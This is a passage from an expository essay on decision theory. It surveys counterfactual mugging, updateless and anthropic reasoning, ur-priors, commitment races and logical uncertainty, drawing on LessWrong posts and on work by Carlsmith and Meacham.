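Some forms of dependence cannot come from any finite number of simulations. If F contains a square root, for instance, simulations can only approximate it. Cooper and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that doesn't mention simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding:

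P(situation) = r × N / sum of r × N over all situations.

N is the expected number of times the situation occurs, and r is a weight reflecting how strongly whatever is acting there responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The rule also specifies how the agent's act would change that response. It works whenever F is differentiable everywhere, and the best policy is again ratifiable.

The rule lets a CDT agent pay in the mugging even if Omega predicts by studying the agent's brain. Omega's prediction on heads and the agent's choice on tails each occur with probability 0.5 and depend equally on the agent's policy, so the agent can give each a credence of 1/2. The expected value of paying is again $4,950.

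But the agent has to believe that it might be a prediction in Omega's mind, even though nobody is running a conscious copy of it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves, and a correct prediction behaves just as the agent does. This is hard to accept if the agent takes its own experience as evidence that it is more than a prediction. The rule also allows infinitely many sets of credences for each problem. These credences seem designed more to make CDT agree with a good plan than to estimate where the agent is, and Cooper and colleagues say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

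Even this freedom is not always enough. In one of their examples, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine -100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink, but an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would gain by drinking, and if it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference because the real agent won't drink anyway. It therefore prefers to drink.

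Cooper and colleagues proved that no reasonable self-locating credences can prevent this. By "reasonable" they mean only that the agent gives some credence to being an exact copy of itself that exists, and none to situations that cannot arise under its policy. The problem arises because the predictor's behaviour jumps when the chance of drinking rises above zero. The method can also fail if the real agent and its simulation can't randomise independently.

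### Agents that don't care, or can tell

The argument for paying also depends on whom the simulation cares about. As in Bomb, a selfish simulation that is about to end has nothing to gain, so a selfish agent has no reason to pay. If the agent has an even chance of being the simulation, paying is worthwhile only if it values a dollar for the real agent at more than one cent of its own.

An agent that cares about its counterpart in a branch that never happened needs the same minimum concern. But if the coin landed heads, the simulation only has to care about a real agent who exists and will receive the money. The simulation also has the real agent's memories and plans, and many people would expect such a copy to care about the original. Someone who thinks survival requires a continuous body has less reason to care.

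The argument fails if the agent can tell that it is real. Suppose the real agent wears blue shoes and the simulation wears red ones, and the colour doesn't affect what either would do. An agent that sees blue shoes is certain of tails again, so it refuses, and Omega correctly predicts this from the simulation in red shoes. Cooper and colleagues use differently coloured shoes to make this point about twins in a prisoner's dilemma. CDT can miss the best policy whenever an agent's choice is linked to another agent's and it knows which of the two it is.

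Omega needs to copy only what affects the agent's decision, so its simulation can leave out the shoes, although some predictors would include them. An updateful agent therefore pays some Omegas and refuses others that are just as accurate, while an agent that follows the policy its prior ranks best pays them all.

### Updating even when it defeats the plan

The gap between planning and acting is a problem only for someone who thinks an agent should do what would have been best beforehand. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 post, rejects that view. It defends EDT agents who also update on where they find themselves, either by thirding or by a related rule that favours worlds where a larger share of all observers have the agent's evidence.

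The best-known objection is that such an agent can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Before the Sleeping Beauty experiment, suppose someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She accepts, because it is worth $1.50 on average. At each awakening, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT knows that on tails she will make the same choice twice, so she values the second bet at

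(1/3) × (-$19) + (2/3) × (2 × $6) = $1.67.

She accepts again. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she loses $14 and wins $12, so she is $2 poorer either way. Critics say she has counted the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. A thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT would refuse the second bet.

The post answers that Beauty would commit in advance to taking only the first bet if she could. If she can't, she has to choose when she wakes, and by then she has good reason to think tails more likely. Her choice then isn't a mistake just because both bets together looked bad on Sunday. The post compares this to the view that an agent should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if it has the chance, but should refuse if it is "born into" the problem.

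This extends the ordinary case for refusing to uncertainty about who one is. It still allows paying when the agent may be a simulation, and sometimes it makes the agent too willing to pay. In the $101 version with two simulations, a thirder who follows EDT is sure that its counterparts will choose as it does, so it pays and, judged from the prior, loses 50 cents on average. The post's position implies that this isn't an error for an agent that never chose from that earlier standpoint.

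The post also argues that halfers who follow EDT have no guarantee of doing better. In one of its examples, ten people enter a room and God tosses a coin. On heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and on tails, to all ten. Each person with a jacket may then accept a bet that wins $6 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $6 - 0.5 × $1 = -$0.20 to each person. But a halfer in a red jacket who cares only about their own money values the bet at 0.5 × $6 - 0.5 × $1 = $2.50 and accepts. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses.

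The example works only if the halfer treats having a jacket as no evidence about the coin, reasoning that someone was bound to get one. Many halfers would update on the jacket, since a particular person is ten times as likely to get one if the coin lands tails. The example still supports the post's more general point that the credences needed to match the best plan vary with an agent's decision theory and with how much it cares about others. The post calls adjusting beliefs about the world to fit these factors "bizarrely ad hoc".

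A commenter replied that needing such an adjustment shows that something is wrong with either EDT or the updating rule. He compared them to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it second. Each works, but someone who follows both adds red twice. The post's author answered that this comparison assumes thirding and EDT are both attempts to match the best plan, whereas thirding is a rule about what to believe and EDT is a rule about what to do.

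Another commenter thought it strange that the correct method would be so rare, since most agents that can rewrite themselves would end up updateless. The author replied that those agents' predecessors had bound them, and that he had no such predecessor.

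## Which earlier or hypothetical state of knowledge to use

An agent that pays Omega because paying was the best policy beforehand has to define "beforehand". Nesov's agent heard the rules and the result together, so it can't just recall what it thought before the toss. It could use the beliefs it actually held at some earlier time, or the puzzle's odds for the coin. It could use an "ur-prior", meaning the probabilities it should have with no evidence at all. Or it could construct a state of knowledge that includes Omega's rules but leaves out the result.

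| Source of the prior | What it implies in the mugging | What makes it hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Actual beliefs at an earlier time | Depends on how likely Omega's game then seemed, compared with games that reward refusing | Which time to go back to |
| The odds in the puzzle | Pay, worth $4,950 | Real situations don't come with a statement of the odds |
| An ur-prior | Depends on the same comparison, made without evidence | What someone with no evidence should believe |
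| Omega's rules without the toss | Pay, worth $4,950 | Which facts to leave out, since nobody was ever in this state |

The odds in the puzzle are the easiest to use. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* defended them on the grounds that Omega is simply part of the puzzle and the question is what we would do. But the coin landing tails is also part of the puzzle. Anyone who takes Omega's presence as given, but not the coin's result, needs a reason to treat the two facts differently.

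The stated odds also depend on what the observer knows. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so someone who watched Omega's hand closely enough might have given tails a probability of 99.9 percent while the coin was still in the air. At those odds, paying is worth 0.001 × $10,000 - 0.999 × $100 = -$89.90. Less informed observers would assign even odds, but the agent still needs a reason to adopt their state of knowledge.

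### How far back to rewind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to, and doesn't think that knowingly accepting a lower payoff rules it out. But he worries that nobody has said which earlier state of knowledge to judge the policy from. An agent could use what it knew just before it heard the bad news, what it knew as a child, or what it would have known before birth, imagined as a kind of soul waiting to enter some world. It is hard to say what such a soul would know, or even whether it would know basic logic.

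Actual past beliefs have the advantage that someone held them, but many were foolish. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who grew up in a religion they now reject and would hardly want to follow policies chosen from that standpoint. Imagining a brilliant, well-informed version of that person as a child doesn't solve the problem, because the child must still be ignorant of some things, such as what a predictor has put in the boxes, and someone has to choose which.

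Different starting points can also favour opposite policies. Carlsmith suggests that Parfit's hitchhiker might do better to refuse the ride, to discourage its younger self from going into the desert. Suppose a driver comes across only one stranded traveller in ten, he predicts perfectly, and a life is worth $1 million. Someone who would pay him feels safer and so has a 10 percent chance of getting stranded, while someone who would refuse is more careful and has a 5 percent chance.

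- The payer's expected loss is 0.10 × (0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $100) = $90,001.
- The refuser's expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

Refusing is the better policy when judged from before the trip, but paying is better when judged from the desert as the driver approaches, because it exchanges certain death for a loss of $100. Both standpoints are earlier than the moment of payment, so telling the agent to do what it would have wanted beforehand doesn't determine whether it should pay.

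Another problem is that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it learns things. Suppose Ann hears Omega's rules on Monday and learns on Tuesday that the coin landed tails. Ben sees a coin land tails on Monday, and on Tuesday Omega explains the rules and tells him that this was the coin. By Tuesday night they have the same information. If both go back to what they believed on Monday night, Ann gives heads an even chance and pays, while Ben already knows that the coin landed tails and refuses. Going back to Sunday would remove this difference, but neither had heard of Omega then.

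### Beliefs without any evidence

Meacham's theory ranks strategies by an agent's initial credences, so it also raises this question. He was uncomfortable with taking these to be the first credences the agent ever had, because choosing the first over, say, the last seemed arbitrary. He found an ur-prior more attractive. He also mentioned Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion that an agent use the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation.

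Objective Bayesians think there is one correct ur-prior, the set of probabilities to have without evidence, while subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones. On the subjective view, two agents could face identical muggings with identical evidence, and one could be right to pay and the other right to refuse.

Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines several accounts of what an ur-prior is. They share the rule that an agent's credence in a claim A should be

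cr(A) = up(A given E),

where up is the ur-prior and E is all the agent's current evidence. If the ur-prior is just the agent's initial credences, the rule has nothing to apply to in the case of an agent that has always existed. It also gives no guidance to an agent whose initial credences broke the laws of probability, as a small child's might, unless we add some way of correcting them.

Another account counts any function as an ur-prior if it fits the agent's credences and evidence at every time. This account doesn't require the agent to have had a first moment, but many functions may fit equally well. For example, an agent might come into existence already knowing that Omega's coin had landed tails. Its credence in heads has always been zero, so ur-priors that give heads a probability of 0.5 or 0.001 both fit its history. The agent should pay according to the first ur-prior and refuse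 according to the second, because the threshold for paying is a 1/101 probability of heads.

Meacham finds it more promising to identify the ur-prior with the agent's evidential standards, which are roughly how plausible the agent finds various claims apart from its evidence. These standards are part of its present state of mind. An agent that is certain of tails can therefore judge, without remembering an earlier time, that heads was as likely as tails leaving aside Omega's report. But evidential standards can change, so an agent that ranks its policies by them might make a plan and later reject it. One of the main reasons to choose from a prior was to avoid such reversals.

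None of this gives an agent a reason to pay. Meacham argues that ur-priors help agents correct past mistakes in updating, cope with lost evidence and respond to theories they hadn't thought of before. These are all questions about what to believe, and the rule tells an agent to take account of everything it knows, so an agent that follows it is certain that the coin landed tails. Someone who already thinks an agent should choose its policy from a prior can use an ur-prior, but ranking policies this way needs a separate argument.

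Going back this far also removes the agent's knowledge of who it is. Suppose that on tails Omega asks you for $100, and that on heads it gives $10,000 to a stranger if you would have paid. A selfish agent that knows which person it is would refuse, even before the toss. But an agent that thinks it equally likely to be you or the stranger values a policy of paying at

0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 - 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 = $2,475.

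A selfish agent that ranks policies from that state of knowledge ends up giving money to strangers. Some people may welcome this result. Meacham sketches a theory that uses an objective ur-prior to rank strategies for every possible agent at once, so that different agents can coordinate. Others will think an argument about a coin toss should not give a selfish agent a reason to be charitable.

### Keeping the rules and forgetting the toss

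The $4,950 is calculated from a narrower state of ignorance, in which the agent knows everything about Omega's game except how the coin landed. Carlsmith points out that nobody may ever have been in this state.

Philosophers of science face a similar difficulty, called the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists took the explanation as strong support for the theory. Yet updating on a fact that already has probability 1 changes nothing, so it is hard to see how the oddity could support the theory. One proposal is to ask what a scientist would have believed without knowing about the oddity.

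Meacham objects that this question has no single answer, because there are several ways to imagine the scientist's ignorance. Some of them also give the wrong result. He borrows an example from Patrick Maher about an author who knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If her work had not been popular, she would have denied that popularity was a sign of importance. Asking what she would have thought without the evidence therefore does not reveal what she now takes it to support.

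The mugging has the same problem. The calculation needs an agent that knows the rules but not how the coin landed. If the agent hadn't known that the coin landed tails, perhaps that would have been because Omega never came, in which case it wouldn't have known the rules either. Or perhaps the coin would have landed heads, and the agent would have known that instead.

A more direct way to build the state is to update an ur-prior on only part of the evidence. If B is the part the agent keeps, the probability of heads is up(heads given B). Meacham recommends something like this for old evidence, following Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson, and lets the context of the question determine B. In the mugging, the context gives little help in choosing B, because the two sides disagree about which facts an agent may use to answer the question.

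B must leave out Omega's request as well as the result, because Omega asks for money only on tails, and an agent that remembers the request can work out how the coin landed. If Omega explains its rules only to people it is about to ask, hearing the rules also reveals the result, so B must contain the rules but not the fact that anyone explained them to the agent. We can specify all this for a short puzzle, but only because we already know that we want B to give heads an even chance.

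### No-mega and the magic box

The choice of what to forget matters most when the puzzle includes No-mega, the honest predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The commenter who invented No-mega also imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. You may commit to a policy before you open the box. No-mega then comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays its usual game.

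A later commenter worked out the answer by listing four policies, one for each combination of paying or not paying the two predictors. Paying No-mega achieves nothing, so the only choice that matters is whether to pay Omega. Using a price of $1,000, he found that paying Omega was better if p was below 9/29, or about 0.31. With Nesov's price of $100, the limit rises to the familiar one third.

Suppose p is 0.5 and Omega comes out, tosses the coin and reports tails. The best policy depends on how much of this the agent takes into account.

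| What the agent takes into account | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number on the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| That Omega came out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| That Omega came out and the coin landed tails | -$100 | $0 | Refuse |

An agent that takes only Omega's arrival into account pays, but before it opened the box it would have preferred to be an agent that refuses, because that policy is worth $2,525 more. Payers criticize refusers for giving up a policy that looked better beforehand after learning which branch they are in, and the same criticism applies to this agent.

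Commenters disagreed about whether an updateless agent may take Omega's arrival into account. One said that once Omega appears, its existence is practically certain while No-mega is still very unlikely. Another replied that an updateless agent is not supposed to update at all. He asked why, if the agent may take account of Omega's arrival, it should not also take account of the coin, in which case paying only loses money. He also asked why, if the agent may not take account of Omega's arrival, it should use old probabilities when it has better ones.

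The reply was that an agent should do what its past self would have committed to, and that its past self would have thought meeting Omega alone much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega was also watching. The objector then admitted he had wrongly assumed that how he would respond to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists. No-mega can reward that response in a world where Omega never appears. But this also means that an agent judging its policy by what it knew before the meeting can't dismiss No-mega just because it has met Omega.

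A supporter of paying might answer that a third predictor could reward everyone No-mega would not reward, and that the two cancel out. Let m be the prior probability of meeting Omega, n that of No-mega and r that of the third predictor, and suppose that the agent meets at most one of them. Paying is the better policy if

m × $4,950 + r × $10,000 > n × $10,000,

or n - r < 0.495 × m. If n and r are exactly equal, the agent should pay however unlikely Omega was. But if it gave Omega's game a prior probability of one in a million, No-mega needs to be more likely than the third predictor by only one in two million for refusing to be better. Few people could claim to know such probabilities that precisely. Meeting Omega may suggest that predictors of its kind are more common, but an agent that ranks its policies from before the meeting can't use that evidence.

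The answer also depends on what No-mega predicts. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that he would get No-mega's money only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega. Without that knowledge, he would have no reason to refuse Omega. An agent can thus have a policy of paying Omega when it has never heard of No-mega and reconsidering when it has. The commenter who mentioned the third predictor thought such additions felt like cheating, but admitted he had no formal way to tell a legitimate decision problem from an illegitimate one. An agent that uses the probabilities in the puzzle needs a way to do this, because otherwise anyone can change its choice by adding another predictor to the story.

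### Deciding for a branch with different evidence

Nobody who knows that the coin landed tails would assume that it also landed tails in the heads branch. In 2011, Nesov described a case in which people are much more tempted to assume that what they know in one branch also holds in another.

You are taking a test that asks whether a complicated formula, Q, comes out even or odd. You have no reason to expect one answer over the other, so you type Q into a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time, and it shows "even". Omega then appears and asks you to consider the counterfactual in which you typed in the same formula and the calculator showed "odd". You decide what Omega writes on the test sheet in that counterfactual.

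People who discussed the case defended different answers, which correspond to different views about what evidence to use.

| Evidence about Q | Probability that Q is even | Probability that Q is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Your calculator showed "even" | 99% | 1% |
| Both displays | 50% | 50% |
| The calculator in the other branch showed "odd" | 1% | 99% |

The argument for writing "even" is that Q is the same number in both branches. You are 99 percent sure it is even, so the calculator in the other branch probably made a mistake, and you can correct it.

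Someone who counts both displays as evidence has two equally reliable readings that contradict each other. Given your display, Q is even with probability 0.99, and if so, the calculator shows "odd" in 1 percent of possible cases. Q is odd with probability 0.01, and if so, the calculator shows "odd" in 99 percent of them. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.0099 either way, so neither answer does better on average. One commenter who reasoned this way chose "odd" because he disliked risk. He preferred being wrong in a small fraction of worlds to having an equally small chance of being wrong in nearly all of them.

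An updateless agent ranks its policies using the probabilities it assigned before it used the calculator. The probability that Q is odd and the calculator shows "odd" is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the probability that Q is even and the calculator shows "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The instruction affects the test sheet only in these two cases, so "odd" is right 99 times in 100. This assumes that Omega follows the instruction wherever the calculator showed "odd", whether Q is odd or even.

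Other participants thought the case was too vague to have one answer. Q is still almost certainly even if Omega changes only what appears on the display, but odd if Omega undoes an error inside the calculator. The answer also depends on why Omega chose this counterfactual. If it was always going to describe a branch that contradicts your calculator, you learn nothing new about Q from the description. If it effectively ran its own calculator and happened to get "odd", that counts as a second reading, and odd and even are equally likely.

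The difficulty doesn't depend on arithmetic. One commenter replaced the formula with a loose coin in a sealed box and the calculator with an unreliable scanner, and another commenter saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

A more extreme version makes the updateless answer harder to accept. Suppose you determined that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion, while the person in the other branch has only an old calculator, which is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Combining the two results gives odds of about 111 billion to 1 that Q is even. The updateless answer is still to write "odd", because before either result came in, an old calculator showing "odd" would have been right nine times in ten.

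The case shows that forgetting an observation also means forgetting whatever one concluded from it. An agent that sets aside its calculator's display has no reason to think that Q is even, although Q has the same value in every branch. Nesov was not fully satisfied with the updateless analysis either. On that analysis, what we learn from a calculator is knowledge only in the sense that it tells us how to bet. He thought this failed to explain the obvious sense in which someone who reads the display comes to know the answer.

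### Committing too early

Rewinding a long way has a practical danger too, because an agent that knows very little may commit to something disastrous. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how agents could be drawn into such commitments. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten others whom they expect to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, so each has a reason to commit before the others do.

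His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing -1 and crashing -10, and that two drivers who both wait will both swerve and get 0. If a driver thinks there is a probability c that the other will throw out the wheel at the same moment, the options are worth

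- throwing out the wheel: (1 - c) × 1 - c × 10 = 1 - 11c
- waiting, and swerving if necessary: -c.

Throwing out the wheel is better if c is below 10 percent. If two drivers each put c at 5 percent, they will both throw out their wheels and crash, even though each followed the policy that was best by its own prior.

Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many early commitments at once. How early a commitment is depends on how little the agent has learned about others by then, not on clock time. An updateless agent can have a policy of learning more before it decides, which will usually be a good policy. But waiting is risky in a race, because others may notice that the agent is still open to persuasion and commit themselves first. Everyone would do better if they all learned more before committing, yet each agent gains by committing before the others.

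Kokotajlo worries about this mainly because an artificial intelligence might be able to bind itself just by changing its code. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

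Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the first system has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could have had. If the first demands its Nash share and the second demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to about $117. Each then sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war years after making their commitments.

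Kokotajlo held his claims tentatively and was not certain the problem was serious. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid such races by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That left a proposal for keeping a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

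When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself. An agent could try to avoid his mistake by building a better-informed prior that includes everything it has learned about bargaining and other agents. But it would then also know which agents had already committed themselves. In Chicken, a driver whose opponent has no steering wheel will swerve if they take this into account, but may crash if they set it aside. Deciding to forget only how Omega's coin landed doesn't settle whether a driver should take the missing wheel into account.

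## Muggings that turn on a mathematical fact

An agent that sets aside how a coin landed can still picture a world in which the coin landed the other way. Carlsmith describes a mugging that depends on a remote digit of pi, where the agent can't picture such a world. Omega doesn't yet know whether the digit is odd or even. It commits to asking you for $1,000 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it will give you $1,000,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. Omega then finds that the digit is odd and asks for the money.

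To someone who hasn't worked out the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 - 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and refusing is worth nothing. The sum looks just like the one for a coin, but the even branch was never possible. The digit was always odd, and nobody had done the arithmetic that rules out the alternative. Nesov's coin was deterministic, so it was never going to land heads either, but there is nothing contradictory about a world in which Omega's hand moved a little differently. A world in which this digit is even would contradict the definition of pi.

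Carlsmith used a digit to make it harder to justify paying by appealing to concern for one's counterparts in other worlds. He noted that some version of this justification might still work, depending on how Omega chose the digit.

### How much mathematics the prior contains

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a mathematical fact that is already settled. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects most readers to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten, even though nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed. Five of the ten digits are even, which gives the 50 percent in Carlsmith's case.

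These are sensible betting odds, but they violate the standard laws of probability. Under those laws, whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, and every digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) took this as a sign that logical uncertainty might need different rules. Another replied that the odds are inconsistent only for someone who is logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from what they know.

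If h is the prior probability that the digit is even, paying is worth h × $1,000,000 - (1 - h) × $1,000. Paying is the better policy if h is greater than 1/1001.

| Mathematics in the prior | Probability of even | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| No work on this digit | 50% | $499,500 |
| A calculator that shows "odd" and is right 99% of the time | 1% | $9,010 |
| A calculator that shows "odd" and is right 99.99% of the time | 0.01% | -$899.90 |
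| Every mathematical truth | 0 | -$1,000 |

An agent needs h before it can calculate an expected utility, so it can't use that calculation to choose a row. It can't get h from the two branches either, because, as the post *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out, even is certain in one and odd in the other.

Ignorance doesn't always mean even odds. In that post's example, Omega works out the first digit of 2^65,536, asks for $10 if it is even, and pays $9 if it is odd and the agent would have paid. The first digit is 2. But large numbers of this kind start with small digits more often than with large ones, a pattern known as Benford's law, which gives an even first digit a probability of 39.11 percent. Paying is then worth

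0.6089 × $9 - 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57.

An agent that forgets the digit but remembers Benford's law pays, while one that forgets both refuses because, at even odds, a policy of paying would lose 50 cents on average.

### Nesov's edited program

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, argued that replacing the coin with a digit of pi makes no real difference. In his version, Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th digit is 8, an even number, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd.

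To explain how Omega could make its prediction, Nesov turned to the next digit, which is 5. Omega has to find out whether the agent would have paid if this digit had been even. Suppose the agent is a program that pays only if it calculates that the digit is odd. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the program would pay, but only because the digit is odd. So Omega replaces the parity calculation with the answer "even" and runs the rest. The edited program refuses, and the agent gets no prize. Nesov thought that Omega does the same with a coin, replacing the agent's knowledge of one result with the other.

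He concluded that the agent should pay in both cases. He was surer of this for an ideal agent than for humans, and admitted he had changed his mind more than once.

Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the 10,000th positive integer, or zero, instead of the digit of pi. It is hard to see how Omega could work out what someone would do if zero were odd. Nesov answered that the cases differ in degree. Hardly any of an agent's other beliefs depend on a remote digit of pi, so Omega can find where the digit enters the agent's thinking and change it there. A belief about whether 1 is even is tied to almost everything the agent knows about numbers, so it would be much harder to edit.

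Dai wasn't persuaded, and decided that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false mathematical claim were true, because it depends on how Omega's program carries out the edit. An agent that knew Omega's program would rewrite itself into whatever form got the prize. No decision theory is good, then, if a good one is a theory that agents never want to replace, even when they face these problems.

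### What the impossible branch would contain

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call a supposition of this kind a counterpossible and describe two approaches to reasoning about it, one based on graphs and the other on searching for proofs. Ordinary logic does not help, because a false supposition implies everything. If a digit is odd, then "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" both count as true.

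As an illustration, a commenter under Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in the usual digit-by-digit way would get 38. But a computer that multiplies in binary never works out 3 × 3, so it is unclear what to change in its calculation.

Dai noticed that the question has a definite answer if Omega only asks what the agent would do after being told that the digit is odd. Omega can run the agent's program with that message as its input. In Carlsmith's case, though, an agent that can check the digit can exploit this by adopting the policy of paying only if its calculation contradicts what Omega says.

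| Policy | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whenever asked | -$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| Pay only if the calculation shows "even" | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the digit is even, the simulated agent hears "odd", calculates "even" and pays, so the real agent gets the million. If the digit is odd, the real agent confirms that it is odd and keeps its $1,000. Omega can prevent this by also editing the simulated agent's calculation, but then it has to decide which steps to edit. If it misses an unusual method of calculating pi, two agents that would respond identically to every request could receive different rewards because they do arithmetic differently.

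The editing also gives the agent a reason to doubt its own arithmetic. Dai suggested that an agent that calculates "odd" should ask whether the digit is odd or whether the agent is a simulation whose answer Omega has changed. Such an agent could pay while still believing that mathematical truths could not have been different. This is the argument from self-locating uncertainty again, so it works only if the simulation cares about the real agent's money.

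Another proposal, made by the post's author in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is that Omega should compare the lengths of proofs and go by the shorter one. If the digit is even, one can prove both "if it is odd, the agent pays" and "if it is odd, the agent refuses". For an agent that pays when asked, the first proof may need only a few lines of the agent's program. The second will be far longer, because it has to calculate the digit and then use the contradiction with the assumption that the digit is odd.

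A commenter asked what would happen if the digit's parity also had a very short proof, since the agent might then lose the prize through no fault of its own. The author replied that a fact that easy may not work as a coin, because the agent would have known it before it could commit to anything. That seems right, but it makes the correct choice depend on how hard the fact is for a particular agent to work out.

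### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) describes a case in which Omega doesn't have to predict anything. You want only to maximise paperclips, and another agent wants only to maximise staples. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide what kind of universe to make and who controls it.

| Millionth digit | Who has control | Paperclips the universe could produce | Staples it could produce |
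|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | You | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Even | The other agent | 10^20 | 10^10 |

Omega reports that the digit is odd, and you calculate the same result. The staple maximiser then asks you to hand over the universe. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever got control should give it to the other. Keeping control had an expected value of 0.5 × 10^10 paperclips, compared with 0.5 × 10^20 for the exchange. Now that you know the digit, handing over control gets you no paperclips.

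Dai did not say whether the staple maximiser is right. If it is, he asked how far the principle extends, and whether you must also honour deals you would have made without knowing the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is wrong, he asked whether you should also have refused the exchange before you knew the digit it depended on. He saw a practical version of the problem when two people build an AI together. They could agree now on how much weight it gives each person's goals, or let it work out a fair compromise later, when it knows much more about what each of them stands to gain.

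One commenter at first defended refusing to give up control. He argued that both agents can calculate the digit, so they should use it, and once they do, the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. Someone then asked him to imagine hearing about the arrangement before he could calculate the digit, with a chance to replace himself with a different agent, and argued that he would surely choose one that gives up control. The commenter changed his mind, changed it back, and finally said he no longer knew how to think about such decisions.

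The bargain also works only if the two agents reason alike. You can't observe what the staple maximiser would have done with control in a universe that couldn't exist. If it would have kept control, you have no reason to give yours up.

### Writing a successor

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* turned the thought about replacing oneself into an argument for paying. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program that will face the mugging. The program will have plenty of computing power, and the AI will receive whatever it wins or loses. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if Omega asks. With Carlsmith's sums, choosing "pay" means accepting a bet that wins $1,000,000 if the digit is even and loses $1,000 if it is odd. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi at all will take that bet.

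If the AI wants to remain an agent it would not replace, it must therefore keep its original odds permanently. It will pay even once the digit seems as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether anyone can see a way to avoid it.

This argument, like the one about rewriting oneself before a coin toss, gives an agent who already knew the digit before hearing of Omega no reason to pay.

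Keeping the original odds could also make an agent do badly on ordinary bets. Suppose someone offers it $100 for correctly stating whether the digit is odd or even. If it ignores the result of its calculation, it can only guess, and its expected winnings are $50. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to design an agent that would pay Omega but still calculate the digit for an ordinary bet.

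The agent in the notes chooses a program to run instead of choosing an answer. For the straight bet it picks a program that calculates the digit, and for the mugging it picks one that pays. Its prior covers several mathematical theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", one of which must be inconsistent. The agent estimates each program's outcome by sampling proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length. If long proofs get little weight, a contradiction that takes an enormous calculation to reach will barely affect the estimates. The design works "given a suitable prior", so someone still has to decide which false theories the agent should take seriously.

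### Whose ignorance to use

One answer is to judge the policy from the predictor's evidence. Carlsmith's Omega made its commitment before it knew the digit, so the odds were even given what it knew, and paying was a good policy however much the agent already knew. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* defended a similar view. He thought an agent should ask how Omega came to pick that particular mathematical fact, and use the agent's own uncertainty about that process.

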